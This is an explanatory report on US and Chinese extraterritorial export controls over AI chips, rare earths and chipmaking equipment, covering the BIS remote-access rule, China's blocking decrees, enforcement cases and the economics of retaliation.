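The rule also requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, no matter who will use them. BIS considers the risk of diversion unusually high in these countries. The Commerce Secretary can add others after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, do not need this licence if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can. The exclusion applies only to the country requirement, so the rule on remote access still applies if the American company rents more than 12,000,000 TPP to a Chinese developer.

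BIS also warned that it will monitor countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status in the US export control system. It may add foreign companies that take part in evasion to the Entity List.

A separate change affects chip plants, which must presume that certain advanced logic chips are restricted. BIS has given them fewer ways to overcome that presumption when the chip's designer is in a country to which AI chips can't be exported without a licence. Without this change, a Chinese-owned designer in such a country might have found it easier to have its own AI chips made in Taiwan than to rent American ones.

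### A Malaysian operator with a Chinese tenant

In a hypothetical case, a Malaysian-owned company runs a data centre in the state of Johor with 4,000 H200 chips. Since early 2026 it has rented 1,000 of them to the Singapore subsidiary of an AI developer in Shenzhen, which trains language models on them. The operator has to work through five questions:

1. **Are the chips under US control?** Yes, under the foreign direct product rule.
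2. **Is the customer covered?** Yes. The tenant is a Singapore company, but its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Shenzhen.
3. **Does the exception for recommender systems apply?** No. The tenant is training language models.
4. **Is the computing power significant?** Yes. The total is 1,000 × 15,800, or 15.8 million TPP. Moving half the chips to a second, linked site would not change it.
5. **When does the operator need a licence?** By 17 February 2027, because the service began before BIS published the rule.

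The operator then has four choices:

| Choice | Position under the US rule |
|---|---|
| Obtain a licence by the deadline | The service can continue on the licence's terms |
| Reduce the tenant to 750 chips | 11.85 million TPP, so no licence |
| End the contract | No licence |
| Continue unchanged without a licence | Future export restrictions |

The last choice is the riskiest for a company that wants to grow. If the operator orders another 2,000 H200s to serve Malaysian banks, the supplier needs a US licence just because the chips are going to Malaysia, and BIS can refuse it without an on-site check in Johor.

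Reducing the tenant to 750 chips is the simplest way to comply, but the operator must make sure the tenant is not also renting through another customer. BIS expects data centres to carry out "robust due diligence", including checks on indirect Chinese ownership. If a second tenant using 100 chips turns out to belong to a company in Beijing, the combined total rises to 13.4 million TPP, and the operator may be over the threshold again.

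### The case for the rule and the objections

BIS calls the rule a "logical extension of existing controls". It fears that Chinese companies will train models that help to develop weapons, plan cyberattacks or spread disinformation. A rented chip can train the same model as one that the company owns, so a control on sales alone leaves much of that risk in place. In its press release, Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau describes its aim as bringing the rules on remote access into line with those on physical shipments. (US officials now use "super intelligence" for AI because of an executive order.)

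The argument is strong for large training runs. It is weaker as a reason to treat renting exactly like buying, because an operator can switch off a rented chip, but nobody can take back one already in Shenzhen. BIS partly accounts for this difference by exempting small rentals and reviewing larger ones individually. But a developer could rent 700 H200s from each of five unconnected data centres and stay below the exemption threshold at every one. It would struggle to train a single large model across them, but it could run many smaller experiments or serve finished models to customers.

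The data centre industry's practical objection is that operators must find out who ultimately owns a customer and what it does with the chips. Many customers regard their use of the chips as a trade secret. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites as the main subjects for industry comments.

Companies also have reason to wonder who decides American policy. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, although BIS issued it and has to administer it. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, had never before seen BIS issue a rule that it had not written.

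According to Morrison Foerster, US partners and allies and the industry protested against the AI Diffusion Rule, the global licensing scheme of January 2025, before BIS decided not to enforce it. The new rule is narrower, but it again requires licences for friendly countries, and for only a few of them.

Malaysia and the other four host countries can therefore object that the rule favours American-owned data centres over local ones, and that it threatens governments with trade penalties for tolerating business that may be legal under their own laws. BIS can reply that the five countries present a real risk of diversion and that it can punish an American parent more easily than a foreign one. Those reasons justify closer checks on local companies, but a trustworthy Malaysian operator still has to wait for a licence that its American competitor does not need.

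### China's replies

On 17 November, the day after BIS released the rule, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called it "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). He accused the United States of interfering in normal trade between China and other countries.

MOFCOM said the rule disrupted the chip supply chain and departed from the two presidents' consensus. It asked Washington to return to consultation and promised unspecified countermeasures should the United States "insist on going its own way" (English version in Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, notes that the warning came days before Xi and Trump were due to meet, which gave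 Beijing a reason to threaten countermeasures but hold off on imposing them.

China had carried out a similar threat in August 2026, in response to measures by the US Federal Communications Commission and Department of Homeland Security. It tightened controls on exports of drone components to the United States, put six American entities on a countermeasure list and opened a security investigation into imported printers and copiers. Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026) reports that MOFCOM called this response "generally restrained" and promised more if Washington introduced new restrictions.

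All these August measures targeted the United States or American companies and products. To discourage data centres in Malaysia from obeying the new rule, Beijing would have to pressure companies in third countries. In the spring, it had acquired new ways to do so.

### Decrees 834 and 835

The State Council issued Decree 834, on supply chain security, and Decree 835, on "improper extraterritorial jurisdiction" by foreign states. Law firms date them differently. Linklaters' *China new rules on supply chain security* gives 31 March and 7 April 2026 respectively, while Debevoise's *China's New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026) gives 7 and 13 April. The earlier dates are probably when the premier signed the decrees, and the later ones when they were published.

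Article 15 of Decree 834 lets Chinese authorities investigate a foreign company that interrupts normal transactions with Chinese parties "in violation of normal market transaction principles" or discriminates against them. The authorities can then restrict the company's trade with China, forbid Chinese companies to deal with it and bar its staff from the country. Debevoise thinks China could use the article to retaliate against companies that refuse to sell to Chinese customers because of foreign export controls.

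Decree 835 works in two stages. First, the Ministry of Justice decides whether a foreign measure is improper. It considers international law, the connection between the foreign state and the conduct it regulates, and the harm to China. Once it has identified a measure, nobody may implement it or help to implement it. The law firm Reed Smith describes the main ways to enforce this ban:

- **The Malicious Entity List.** The authorities can list foreign companies and individuals that promote or help to implement the measure. They can then freeze listed parties' assets in China, fine them and stop their trade with Chinese companies. They can do the same to companies that a listed party controls.
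- **Prohibition orders.** The Ministry of Justice can order a particular company to stop applying the measure. A company that disobeys risks fines and restrictions on trade, data and travel.
- **Lawsuits.** A Chinese company that suffers a loss because someone implemented the measure can sue in a Chinese court for compensation.

In special circumstances, Chinese citizens and organisations can apply for permission to comply with the foreign measure. Debevoise reads this as excluding foreign companies, although their Chinese subsidiaries could apply.

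The Ministry of Justice first used Decree 835 against Europe. Squire Patton Boggs' *China's first prohibition order targets the EU Foreign Subsidies Regulation* reports that on 15 May 2026 the ministry ruled against an EU investigation into whether Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, had received unfair subsidies.

### The first blocking order

On 2 May 2026, two weeks before the Nuctech decision, MOFCOM issued its first blocking order, which forbids Chinese citizens and organisations to recognise, enforce or comply with US sanctions on five Chinese oil refiners. The United States had accused the refiners of taking part in deals involving Iranian oil. MOFCOM based the order on its 2021 rules against foreign laws applied abroad and on several statutes, rather than on the newer Decree 835.

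If MOFCOM issued a blocking order of this type against the remote access rule, it could forbid the developer in Shenzhen to cooperate with BIS's requirements. The order would not directly bind the Malaysian operator, but the developer might then refuse to disclose its owners or certify how it uses the chips, and the operator could not complete the checks that BIS expects.

### How obeying Washington could bring penalties in China

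The operator in Johor could comply with the US rule by cutting its tenant from 1,000 chips to 750 in February 2027. The Chinese consequences depend on which power Beijing uses:

| Chinese power | What Beijing must do first | Possible consequence for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Decree 834, Article 15 | Investigate the operator and find discrimination or harm to supply chains | Loss of Chinese customers and suppliers |
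| Decree 835, Malicious Entity List | Identify the US rule as improper, then list the operator | Frozen assets in China and a ban on Chinese business |
| Decree 835, lawsuit | Identify the US rule as improper | Compensation for the tenant's losses |

Decree 834 is the more immediate danger because it requires no formal decision about the American rule. The tenant could correctly complain that a supplier had withdrawn a quarter of its chips solely because the tenant's parent is Chinese. The operator could answer that following the law that governs its own equipment does not violate normal market principles. The decree does not settle which of them is right.

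Decree 835 would expose the operator to greater risk, but the Ministry of Justice would have to act first. *Legislative Restraint and Administrative Buffering* (Zhao and Zhu, 2026), by lawyers at the Chinese firm Global Law Office, also uses Guo's phrase "long-arm jurisdiction" for the conduct that the decree targets. However, a spokesperson's criticism is not a formal determination. If the ministry made one, even applying for a BIS licence might count as helping to implement the American rule, because the operator would have to give US officials information about its Chinese customer.

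The operator might not be able to use US law as an excuse. White & Case's *China issues new countering improper extraterritorial jurisdiction regulations* warns that once China has identified a foreign measure as improper, a foreign company may be unable to cite it as grounds for suspending a contract with a Chinese customer. The operator can apply for a licence in Washington, but it would have nobody in Beijing to ask for an exemption.

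The size of the risk is hard to judge. Debevoise notes that China has rarely used its earlier countermeasures against companies, and White & Case knows of only one publicly reported private lawsuit under the 2021 law against foreign sanctions. An operator with no assets, staff or other customers in China would have little to fear from a Chinese judgment, but one that rents most of its data centre to Chinese companies could lose its business if Beijing told them to leave.

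On 30 November, the US State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the US Trade Representative jointly warned American companies that six recent Chinese decrees put them at risk (Stan, *US warns firms of six Chinese decrees*, 2026). *Trump administration issues new warning to US companies about risks in China* (Scripps News, 2026) describes a growing risk for companies that comply with US law.

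MOFCOM replied on 1 December that China's laws were defensive, drew on other countries' legislation and targeted no particular country. Companies that followed Chinese law had "nothing to worry about", according to People's Daily's *Chinese commerce ministry firmly opposes U.S. business advisory on China* (2026). MOFCOM again blamed American export controls for the risks to business, but this statement announced no countermeasure against the remote access rule.

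Lawyers' advice is mostly about contracts. Debevoise suggests revising termination clauses that refer explicitly to foreign sanctions. A replacement clause could let the operator reduce any tenant's capacity at short notice, without mentioning the United States. That would help with future tenants, but the tenant in Shenzhen signed its contract before the rule existed and would have little reason to agree to the change.

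## What China copied and what it can enforce

China took most of the concepts in its extraterritorial rules from the United States, but it enforces them differently. BIS has fined a German company $36 million for selling German-made sensors to Huawei. MOFCOM relies mainly on cutting companies off from Chinese goods and on the government's police powers over people and shipments inside China.

### The two systems side by side

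The table compares the rules for goods that are already abroad or that foreign companies made there. The Chinese column includes Announcement No. 61, the rare-earth rule now suspended until 10 January 2027.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | US origin, US content, or production with US technology or equipment | Chinese origin, Chinese content, or production with Chinese technology |
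| Activation | Standing rules that apply all the time | An announcement by MOFCOM for each control |
| Value threshold | Usually 25% or 10%, but 0% for certain goods | 0.1% for listed rare-earth products, none set for other goods |
| Ownership rule | 50%, adding together the stakes of listed companies (suspended) | 50%, with no stated method of adding stakes (suspended) |
| Military users | Licence for certain goods going to military users in China and a few other countries | Ban on supplying the US and Japanese militaries; No. 61 would refuse every foreign military |
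| Licensing standard | From case-by-case review to a presumption of refusal, depending on the rule | No. 61: refusal in principle for military users and listed companies, case-by-case review for advanced chips and some AI |
| Public guidance | Long regulations, calculation methods and published penalty orders | Short announcements, some official answers and an email address for questions |
| Appeal against a refusal | To a senior Commerce Department official, whose decision is final | Administrative review, whose result is final |

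China copied the triggers and the ownership rule most closely. Chambers' *Expanding Extraterritorial Jurisdiction*, a lawyers' overview of the October 2025 rules, describes the technology test as modelled on the US foreign direct product rule. China's 50% rule mirrors the US Affiliates Rule, though Jones Day notes that in theory the Chinese rule does not cover subsidiaries of companies on the Unreliable Entity List, a separate Chinese blacklist.

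A control on a trace material needs a low threshold to cover anything, even though the much lower threshold looks like China's most aggressive change. In the earlier example of a $20 magnet, the Chinese dysprosium was worth $1.50, or 7.5% of the price, so a 25% threshold would not have covered even the magnet. A 1% threshold would have covered the magnet but not the $1,000 motor containing it, so MOFCOM could have controlled magnets without including so many ordinary components.

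China's controls on foreign-made products need an announcement to take effect, so on any given day they cover less than the American rules. In *Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Under the Export Control Regulation of China*, Yang and Tong expected the government to issue clear guidelines soon on how much Chinese content would bring a foreign product under control. The only percentage MOFCOM has set since then is the 0.1% for rare earths. The American rules are more predictable, although BIS can also change them overnight, as it did when it widened the Huawei rule in August 2020.

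### American penalties for foreign-made goods

Seagate, a Californian hard-drive maker, kept selling to Huawei after BIS widened that rule, while its only two competitors stopped. BIS (2023) found that Seagate had supplied more than 7.4 million foreign-made drives, worth $1.1 billion, without a licence. It fined the company $300 million, more than twice its estimate of Seagate's profit on the sales, and required several years of audits.

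Bosch is a better test of BIS's power abroad because the company, its factory and its sensors were all German. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Robert Bosch GmbH* (2026), two Bosch subsidiaries sold Huawei about $72 million of sensors and car software between 2020 and 2024. The sensors are ordinary EAR99 goods that detect motion or pressure in phones, watches and cars.

Most of the sensor models contained parts Bosch made on epitaxy machines, which deposit thin crystal layers on silicon. A non-American company supplied the machines, but they were direct products of US technology, so the sensors needed a US licence once Bosch knew they were for Huawei.

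Bosch's mistake began on 25 August 2020, when an employee in Germany emailed the sensor business that the new rule did not affect products with less than 25% US content, provided the content was not of certain listed types. The employee had confused the de minimis rule with the foreign direct product rule, and managers relied on the email for four years.

Bosch's suppliers understood the rule better:

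- In September 2020, a company that assembled and tested chips for Bosch warned that its equipment probably brought them under the rule. Bosch replied that its business complied with US law.
- In February 2021, the supplier of the epitaxy machines asked Bosch to certify that it would not use them to make products for Huawei. Factory staff signed.
- In June 2023, a potential supplier explained the rule and mentioned Seagate's fine. The head of the sensor business concluded that this made the company an unsuitable supplier.

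These letters show how BIS can police factories that its officials never visit. A supplier that fears losing American technology has a reason to question its own customers, and the certificates it collects become evidence later. The system still did not stop Bosch's sales, and BIS learned of them because Bosch reported itself.

The penalty was $36.2 million, exactly half the value of the sales and roughly 0.04% of Bosch's 2024 revenue of about $90 billion. Under the order, BIS may deny Bosch's export privileges for a year if the company does not pay on time, which is a much larger threat than the fine.

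BIS has also punished companies for moving goods through third countries and within China. In February 2026 Applied Materials and its Korean subsidiary agreed to pay $252 million for sending chipmaking equipment assembled in South Korea to a Chinese company on the Entity List. BIS (2026) valued the equipment at $126 million and described the penalty, twice that value, as the legal maximum.

A month earlier, BIS had fined the German engineering group Exyte $1.5 million. Exyte's Chinese subsidiary had arranged 13 deliveries of ordinary factory parts from Chinese suppliers to SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Fines Exyte $1.5 Million for Unlicensed Transfers to China's SMIC* (2026). BIS classified these as transfers within China, so the company needed an American licence for sales from one Chinese business to another.

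### Denial orders, dollars and officers abroad

A denial order bars a company from dealing in goods subject to US export rules and bars others from supplying it with those goods. BIS included one in Seagate's settlement but suspended it for five years, so it would take effect only if Seagate broke the terms. In 2018 BIS activated a denial order against the Chinese telecoms company ZTE, which stopped its main operations within weeks because it could not get American chips and software. BIS lifted the order after ZTE agreed to pay another $1 billion.

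The Treasury Department has a separate power that comes from the dollar. Banks settle most international dollar payments through the United States, so a company on the Treasury's main sanctions list can lose access to dollars and to most international banks. Being on the Entity List does not have this effect, and Huawei, which is on it, can still be paid in dollars. But a foreign company that ignores BIS has to consider that the Treasury could act too.

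American prosecutors can also bring criminal charges. Wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison and fines of $1 million, according to *Export Controls Without Borders* (2026). In the *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026), US officials say they have charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration.

According to the same statement, BIS agents and Singaporean police together visited Megaspeed in June 2025 and interviewed its chief executive. The Singaporean company was under investigation over possible diversion of Nvidia chips, but the statement announced no charges against it. BIS would find such a visit much harder in China, where a company needs MOFCOM's consent to accept one.

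US export control penalties are rising. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) notes that the government has also cut back its training and outreach for companies, which makes mistakes like Bosch's more likely.

### China's enforcement record

MOFCOM acts against foreign companies mainly by cutting off their supplies. On 22 June 2026 it put ten American companies on its restricted list, including MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, which are trying to rebuild American rare-earth production. Nobody in any country may pass Chinese dual-use items to the listed companies, according to Global Times' *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026). MOFCOM presented the listing as a response to the US adding names to its list of Chinese military companies.

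A month later, after the EU sanctioned 14 Chinese and Hong Kong entities, MOFCOM listed 14 companies, universities and institutes from the EU. CMS's *China expands reporting regime for export control* warns that a foreign company that supplies Chinese goods to those MOFCOM listed could face fines and confiscation of its profits. But to collect a fine, the Chinese authorities would need to find the company's money or property in China.

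China can put wider pressure on a company through the Unreliable Entity List than through the restricted list, which concerns only controlled items. The Unreliable Entity List targets foreign companies that cut off or discriminate against Chinese customers, and Zhao and colleagues describe sanctions that include limits on investment, bans on staff entering China and fines. A foreign company with factories in China might fear the Unreliable Entity List more, while one that only buys Chinese magnets would have more to lose from the restricted list.

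Staff in China are the most exposed to enforcement. Morgan Lewis' *Recent China Export Control Actions Signal Active Enforcement for Rare Earths* (2026) calls the detention of two Japanese employees in May 2026 one of the first known cases of its kind. In June, a large Chinese optics company disclosed that anti-smuggling officers in Shanghai had placed its chairman under "compulsory measures", which can include detention. The officers suspected the company of declaring lenses containing germanium as ordinary glass, and reportedly reviewed about three years of export records.

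In July 2026 MOFCOM also introduced formal procedures for reporting violations involving strategic minerals. Employees and competitors can report companies for violations such as shipping through third countries or accepting a foreign government's inspection without permission. In Xinhua's *China improves handling of reports on violations concerning export control* (2026), MOFCOM defended tip-offs as common international practice, which is fair, since BIS runs its own tip line.

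China's published fines are small. Zhong Lun's *Six Compliance Signals Reflected in Customs Administrative Penalties for High-value Cases* gives figures for three cases and says that such cases have generally received lenient treatment. Two of them can be compared with the American settlements, using an exchange rate of 6.8 yuan to the dollar:

| Case | Value of the goods | Penalty | Penalty as a share of value |
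|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate, hard drives | $1.1 billion | $300 million | 27% |
| Applied Materials, chipmaking equipment | $126 million | $252 million | 200% |
| Bosch, sensors and software | $72 million | $36 million | 50% |
| Meishan, rare-earth magnets | $72,000 | $143,000 | 200% |
| Nantong, hafnium wire | $89,000 | $88,000 | 99% |

The Chinese fines are small because the shipments were small. Relative to the value of the goods, they are as heavy as the American ones. But the Nantong exporter's penalty was lighter than the usual fine for a shipment of that value, which is five to ten times the revenue.

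All the Chinese cases concern goods leaving China. By early December 2026 there appeared to be no public report of China fining, prosecuting or blacklisting a foreign company for re-exporting Chinese goods between two other countries. The closest case is the detention of the Japanese employees, which took place in the Chinese port of Dalian.

China has had less time than the United States to build an enforcement record. It first banned such resales in December 2024, and BIS took more than two and a half years after widening the Huawei rule to settle with Seagate. But MOFCOM is also less able to investigate, because it needs the host government's agreement to inspect abroad, and few governments would help it enforce a ban on supplying their own allies.

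China can still influence foreign companies without punishing them. Morgan Lewis reports that Chinese exporters now send customers much more detailed questions about their business, their markets and how they will use the goods. Bosch's suppliers asked similar questions to satisfy BIS. A German buyer that refuses to answer may not get its magnets, and no penalty would appear in any public record.

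### The difference between controlling materials and technology

A state that controls a technology can usually trace it. A chipmaking machine has a serial number, a known owner and a manufacturer that sends engineers to maintain it, so Bosch's suppliers could tell the company which of their processes would bring its products under US rules. But dysprosium is harder to trace once a refinery has melted it with metal from elsewhere.

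Kim Daegwon, a Korean customs broker, suggests in Asia Business Daily's *A Closer Look at China's Ministry of Commerce Announcements* that Chinese officials could trace rare earths through bills of materials, the lists that manufacturers keep of what goes into a product and who supplied it. This would work well for a magnet maker, which buys the metal. But a robot maker's list would normally show the motor and its supplier, not the metal in the motor's magnets, so MOFCOM would have to rely on the declarations that No. 61 requires each seller to pass on.

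Materials are easy to stockpile, especially when each product needs very little. Suppose the Japanese maker of $1,000 positioning units sells 100,000 of them a year, each containing $2 of Chinese dysprosium. A year's supply of dysprosium would cost $200,000, against annual sales of $100 million. After the October 2025 announcements, Project Blue's *China's Ministry of Commerce announces enhanced export controls on rare earths* predicted that buyers would rush to buy before the controls took effect.

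A stockpile would protect the Japanese company if China stopped selling dysprosium, so China's physical hold on the company would weaken while the stock lasted. The company would still need a licence under No. 61 to export the finished units, because the metal in them would still be Chinese.

A factory with American machines is in a similar position. BIS cannot take the machines back, but they need spare parts, software and repairs for years, and the foreign direct product rule can cover everything they make. Unlike a stock of metal, the American technology isn't used up in production.

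In the long run, the strength of a control depends mostly on how easily buyers can find substitutes. Dysprosium from a new Australian or Malaysian refinery works as well as Chinese dysprosium if it is equally pure, but a new chipmaking machine has to match decades of engineering before chipmakers will trust it. With money and time, buyers can therefore escape China's hold over materials more easily than the US hold over chipmaking machines. China's controls can stop a factory more quickly, though, because a car plant can run out of magnets in weeks, while a chip plant that loses access to new machines can keep using its old ones.

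China has tried to delay the substitutes by controlling exports of refining know-how and, in its June listing, cutting MP Materials and USA Rare Earth off from Chinese dual-use items. Asia Business Daily notes that MP Materials once had such help, developing its Californian mine in 2017 with support from Shenghe Resources, a Chinese rare-earth company.

### Whether China's rules count as countermeasures

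Chinese officials condemn American "long-arm jurisdiction", but Chinese lawyers write in their Chambers overview that the 0.1% threshold in Announcement No. 61 "establishes a form of long-arm jurisdiction". According to Yang and Tong, officials defend such rules as necessary for national security, a response to other countries' abuse of export controls, and legitimate under international law.

This defence combines a claim about retaliation with a claim about security. International law gives "countermeasure" a strict meaning. The UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility allow a wronged state to suspend some of its obligations to the state that wronged it, in proportion to the injury, but not its obligations to other states. China's Export Control Law has a similar limit, since Article 48 allows reciprocal measures against the country that abused export controls.

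The July 2026 listings come closest to meeting this standard, if the EU's sanctions were unlawful. China answered 14 listings with 14 of its own. The ban also binds a Brazilian trader who wants to sell Chinese sensors to one of the listed companies, although Brazil had no part in the dispute. But the trader can sell them to anyone else, so the burden is limited.

Announcement No. 61 fails the test. It could have required a Malaysian company to get a Chinese licence to sell magnets to Brazil, though neither Malaysia nor Brazil had restricted exports to China. The rule is also very hard to defend as a response to a particular country's actions, because MOFCOM said that it targeted no particular country.

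China can still argue that the United States treats uninvolved countries the same way. That argument works against the United States, which can hardly call the method illegitimate while using it, but not against Malaysia. According to Yang and Tong, the EU does not claim jurisdiction over re-exports because it doubts that international law justifies this, so it can object to both Chinese and US controls without contradicting itself.

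The justification for the rest of No. 61 depends on the security claim, which is reasonable for missile parts but much weaker for a German washing-machine motor bound for France. MOFCOM might well approve the sale, but the German company would still have to ask a foreign government for permission to make it.

### The same test applied to the United States

Washington does not usually defend its export controls as countermeasures, so its case also depends on security. The Bosch case weakens that argument, because Germany had no dispute with Huawei's customers, the sensors were consumer parts, and BIS's own policy allowed case-by-case review of some products for Huawei below the 5G level. BIS had a coherent aim in trying to weaken Huawei as a company, but pursuing it meant regulating a German factory's sales of phone parts.

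The American government could reply that Bosch chose to use machines based on American technology and signed certificates accepting the conditions. Consent is a better argument than security here, but it does not cover machines that factories had bought before the August 2020 rule existed, and the rule applied to those too. The technology test in No. 61 has the same defect.

European governments have made this objection for decades. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment based on American technology. The European Community protested that the measures violated international law, and the United States withdrew them within months. The dispute did not settle the legal question, and later American rules go much further.

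The United States and China both resist extraterritorial pressure of a kind they apply themselves. BIS requires German and Taiwanese companies to help isolate Huawei, but it also enforces a law that forbids American companies to join certain foreign boycotts of countries friendly to the United States. Congress passed that law mainly because Arab states were pressing foreign companies not to deal with Israel. China's new decree against "improper" foreign jurisdiction considers, among other things, how closely the foreign state is connected with the conduct it regulates. China's own export controls can reach a sale from Japan to the Netherlands over a dollar's worth of dysprosium, which is a slight connection by that test.

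## What two extraterritorial regimes mean for one state's control of AI supply chains

In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman used the term "weaponized interdependence" to describe how states turn global economic networks against one another. A state that controls a hub, such as the dollar payment system, can watch what passes through it and cut others off. Export licensing gives a government both powers, because the seller has to identify the buyer before officials decide whether to allow the sale. If China brings back Announcement No. 61 in January 2027, Washington and Beijing will both have these powers over some sales of chipmaking equipment between other countries.

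### A machine that needs two licences

Suppose a German company sells a €2 million machine for coating wafers to a chip plant in Malaysia. The machine contains €600,000 of American lasers and electronics that would need a US licence if shipped to Malaysia on their own. Those parts make up 30% of the machine's value, above the 25% de minimis threshold, so the company needs a licence from BIS. Even without American parts, the company could need one under the foreign direct product rule if the buyer were a listed Huawei affiliate.

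The machine's positioning unit, worth €200,000, travels in its own crate. Its magnets contain €300 of Chinese dysprosium metal, or 0.15% of the unit's value. No. 61 probably does not cover complete machines, but it covers components with such magnets, so the company would probably need a Chinese licence for the unit. The machine is useless without it. (Germany may require a licence too.)

Either government can stop the sale. BIS might refuse because the Malaysian plant makes chips for Huawei, and MOFCOM might refuse because the plant also makes them for the US Navy. Both would learn who the buyer is and what it plans to produce. MOFCOM would also receive a technical description of a German product that may compete with Chinese ones.

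Suppose BIS approves 90% of such applications and MOFCOM approves 80%. If their decisions are unrelated, both approve 72% (0.9 × 0.8). A plant that needs five such machines, each with its own pair of independent decisions, has a 19% chance of getting all five. In practice, officials would probably treat one plant's applications alike, so its chances would be higher.

The result also depends on whether the two governments object to the same buyers:

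| Approval rates | Both refuse the same buyers | Decisions unrelated | They refuse different buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS 90%, MOFCOM 80% | 80% | 72% | 70% |
| Both 50% | 50% | 25% | 0% |

Allies would tend towards the first column of results. Rivals that each refuse sales to the other's friends would be closer to the last column, where two governments that each approve half of all sales can together block every sale.

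Needing two licences also lengthens the wait. Suppose each licence independently takes either 6 or 14 weeks with equal probability, an average of 10. A company that applies to both governments at once must wait for the slower licence. That takes 14 weeks in three cases out of four, so the average wait is 12 weeks. If one government requires the other's licence first, the average is 20 weeks.

Nvidia's H200 chips have already needed approval from both Washington and Beijing, although China used an ordinary import control. By May 2026, four months after easing its policy, BIS had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, but Nvidia had delivered none. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress that "very few" had shipped, according to The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*. By August, China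 was letting in limited numbers for ByteDance and Tencent under case-by-case import licences, according to James (2026), *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

BIS has approved the sale of more than 879,000 AI chips to China, out of 3.4 million requested, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products in the quarter to 25 October and then stopped shipping them. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the company gave no reason. At an assumed $25,000 a chip, that quarter's sales come to about 96,000 chips, or 11% of the number approved.

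### When retaliation costs more than enforcement gains

A state that enforces an AI export rule may slow a rival's military AI, but it also risks retaliation. In the simplest version of the calculation, enforcement is worthwhile only if

B > p × L

where B is the benefit of enforcing the rule, p is the probability that the rival retaliates because of it, and L is the loss if it does. The formula ignores lost sales and administrative costs, which would make enforcement less attractive.

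If a rule is worth $10 billion to the United States and retaliation would cost it $100 billion, enforcing the rule is worthwhile only if the probability of retaliation is below 10%. The expected cost of retaliation is $5 billion at a probability of 5% and $20 billion at 20%.

The loss could be much larger than that. *How to Fight an Economic War* (Fishman, 2026) cites an estimate by US Geological Survey researchers that losing 30% of America's neodymium supply would reduce its GDP by 2.2%, or more than $600 billion. China earned only about $3.4 billion from all its exports of rare earths and magnets in 2024. If the US could lose $600 billion, the same $10 billion rule is worth enforcing only if the risk of retaliation is below 1.7%.

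The $600 billion figure is better treated as a bad case than as a forecast. China's April 2025 controls left out neodymium, and a severe shortage would push both governments to negotiate long before losses had built up for a full year. Comparing the $600 billion with $3.4 billion also understates China's costs, because an embargo gives customers a reason to fund other suppliers and the United States could retaliate. The Congressional Research Service's *China Issues New Export Control Law and Related Policies* (2020) warned that Chinese controls could backfire by speeding up the separation of the two countries' technology industries.

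Each term in the formula can change:

- **The benefit** is larger when the rival has no other source. A ban on chip sales achieves little if the target can rent the same chips in Malaysia or buy comparable ones at home.
- **The probability of retaliation** is higher when a rule hits a large Chinese company during a truce than when it hits a small smuggler. It is lower if Beijing expects a painful reply. A government that drops its rules whenever a rival threatens it also invites more threats.
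- **The loss** shrinks with stockpiles and alternative suppliers. If the $100 billion loss came evenly over a six-month embargo, a three-month stockpile would halve it, and the break-even probability would rise from 10% to 20%.

Other countries bear part of the loss. In the Nexperia dispute, Honda halted production in Mexico although Mexico was not involved. If officials in Washington count only American losses, they will enforce some rules that leave the United States and its allies worse off as a group.

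The benefit also depends on the rule's purpose. Fishman distinguishes between weakening a rival and changing its behaviour. The United States should cut off chips now if it wants to weaken China's AI industry, but to deter an attack on Taiwan, it would do better to let China become dependent on American technology and hold the threat of a cutoff in reserve. Both approaches have had supporters in the Trump administration. Secretary of State Marco Rubio pushed for tighter restrictions, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted China "addicted" to American chips.

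### Three views of American leverage

In April 2025 the economist Adam Posen argued in *Foreign Affairs* that China has "escalation dominance", meaning that it can answer any American economic weapon with a stronger one. According to Fishman's summary, Posen wanted Washington to seek détente until it depended less on Chinese goods. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Weaponizing Interdependence* supports part of this view with the events of 2025, when the EU accepted high American tariffs without retaliating, but China used its hold on minerals and its purchases of American farm goods to make Washington lower tariffs and narrow its export restrictions.

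The best argument for this view is that American factories ran out of Chinese magnets faster than they could replace them. A strong version of the view holds that, because of China's reach, the United States can no longer enforce its rules effectively on its own. The Council on Foreign Relations does not go that far, and still calls American influence over the world economy "unrivalled".

Fishman, a former sanctions official who is now at the council, thinks this pessimism understates American strength. He says a state controls a chokepoint if it has a near monopoly, buyers cannot find substitutes quickly, and cutting off supply hurts the target much more than the state itself. Both countries have chokepoints by this test. Nvidia has more than 85% of the market for AI chips, and China similarly dominates rare-earth refining. But refining is mainly expensive and dirty, while advanced chip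 technology, jet engines and the dollar are far harder to replace.

He argues that the American weakness is political, because presidents retreat when markets fall. He recommends that the United States build enough alternative supply with its allies to break China's monopoly, and prepare threats that would deter Beijing from escalating. The alternative supply would reduce L, and the threats would reduce p.

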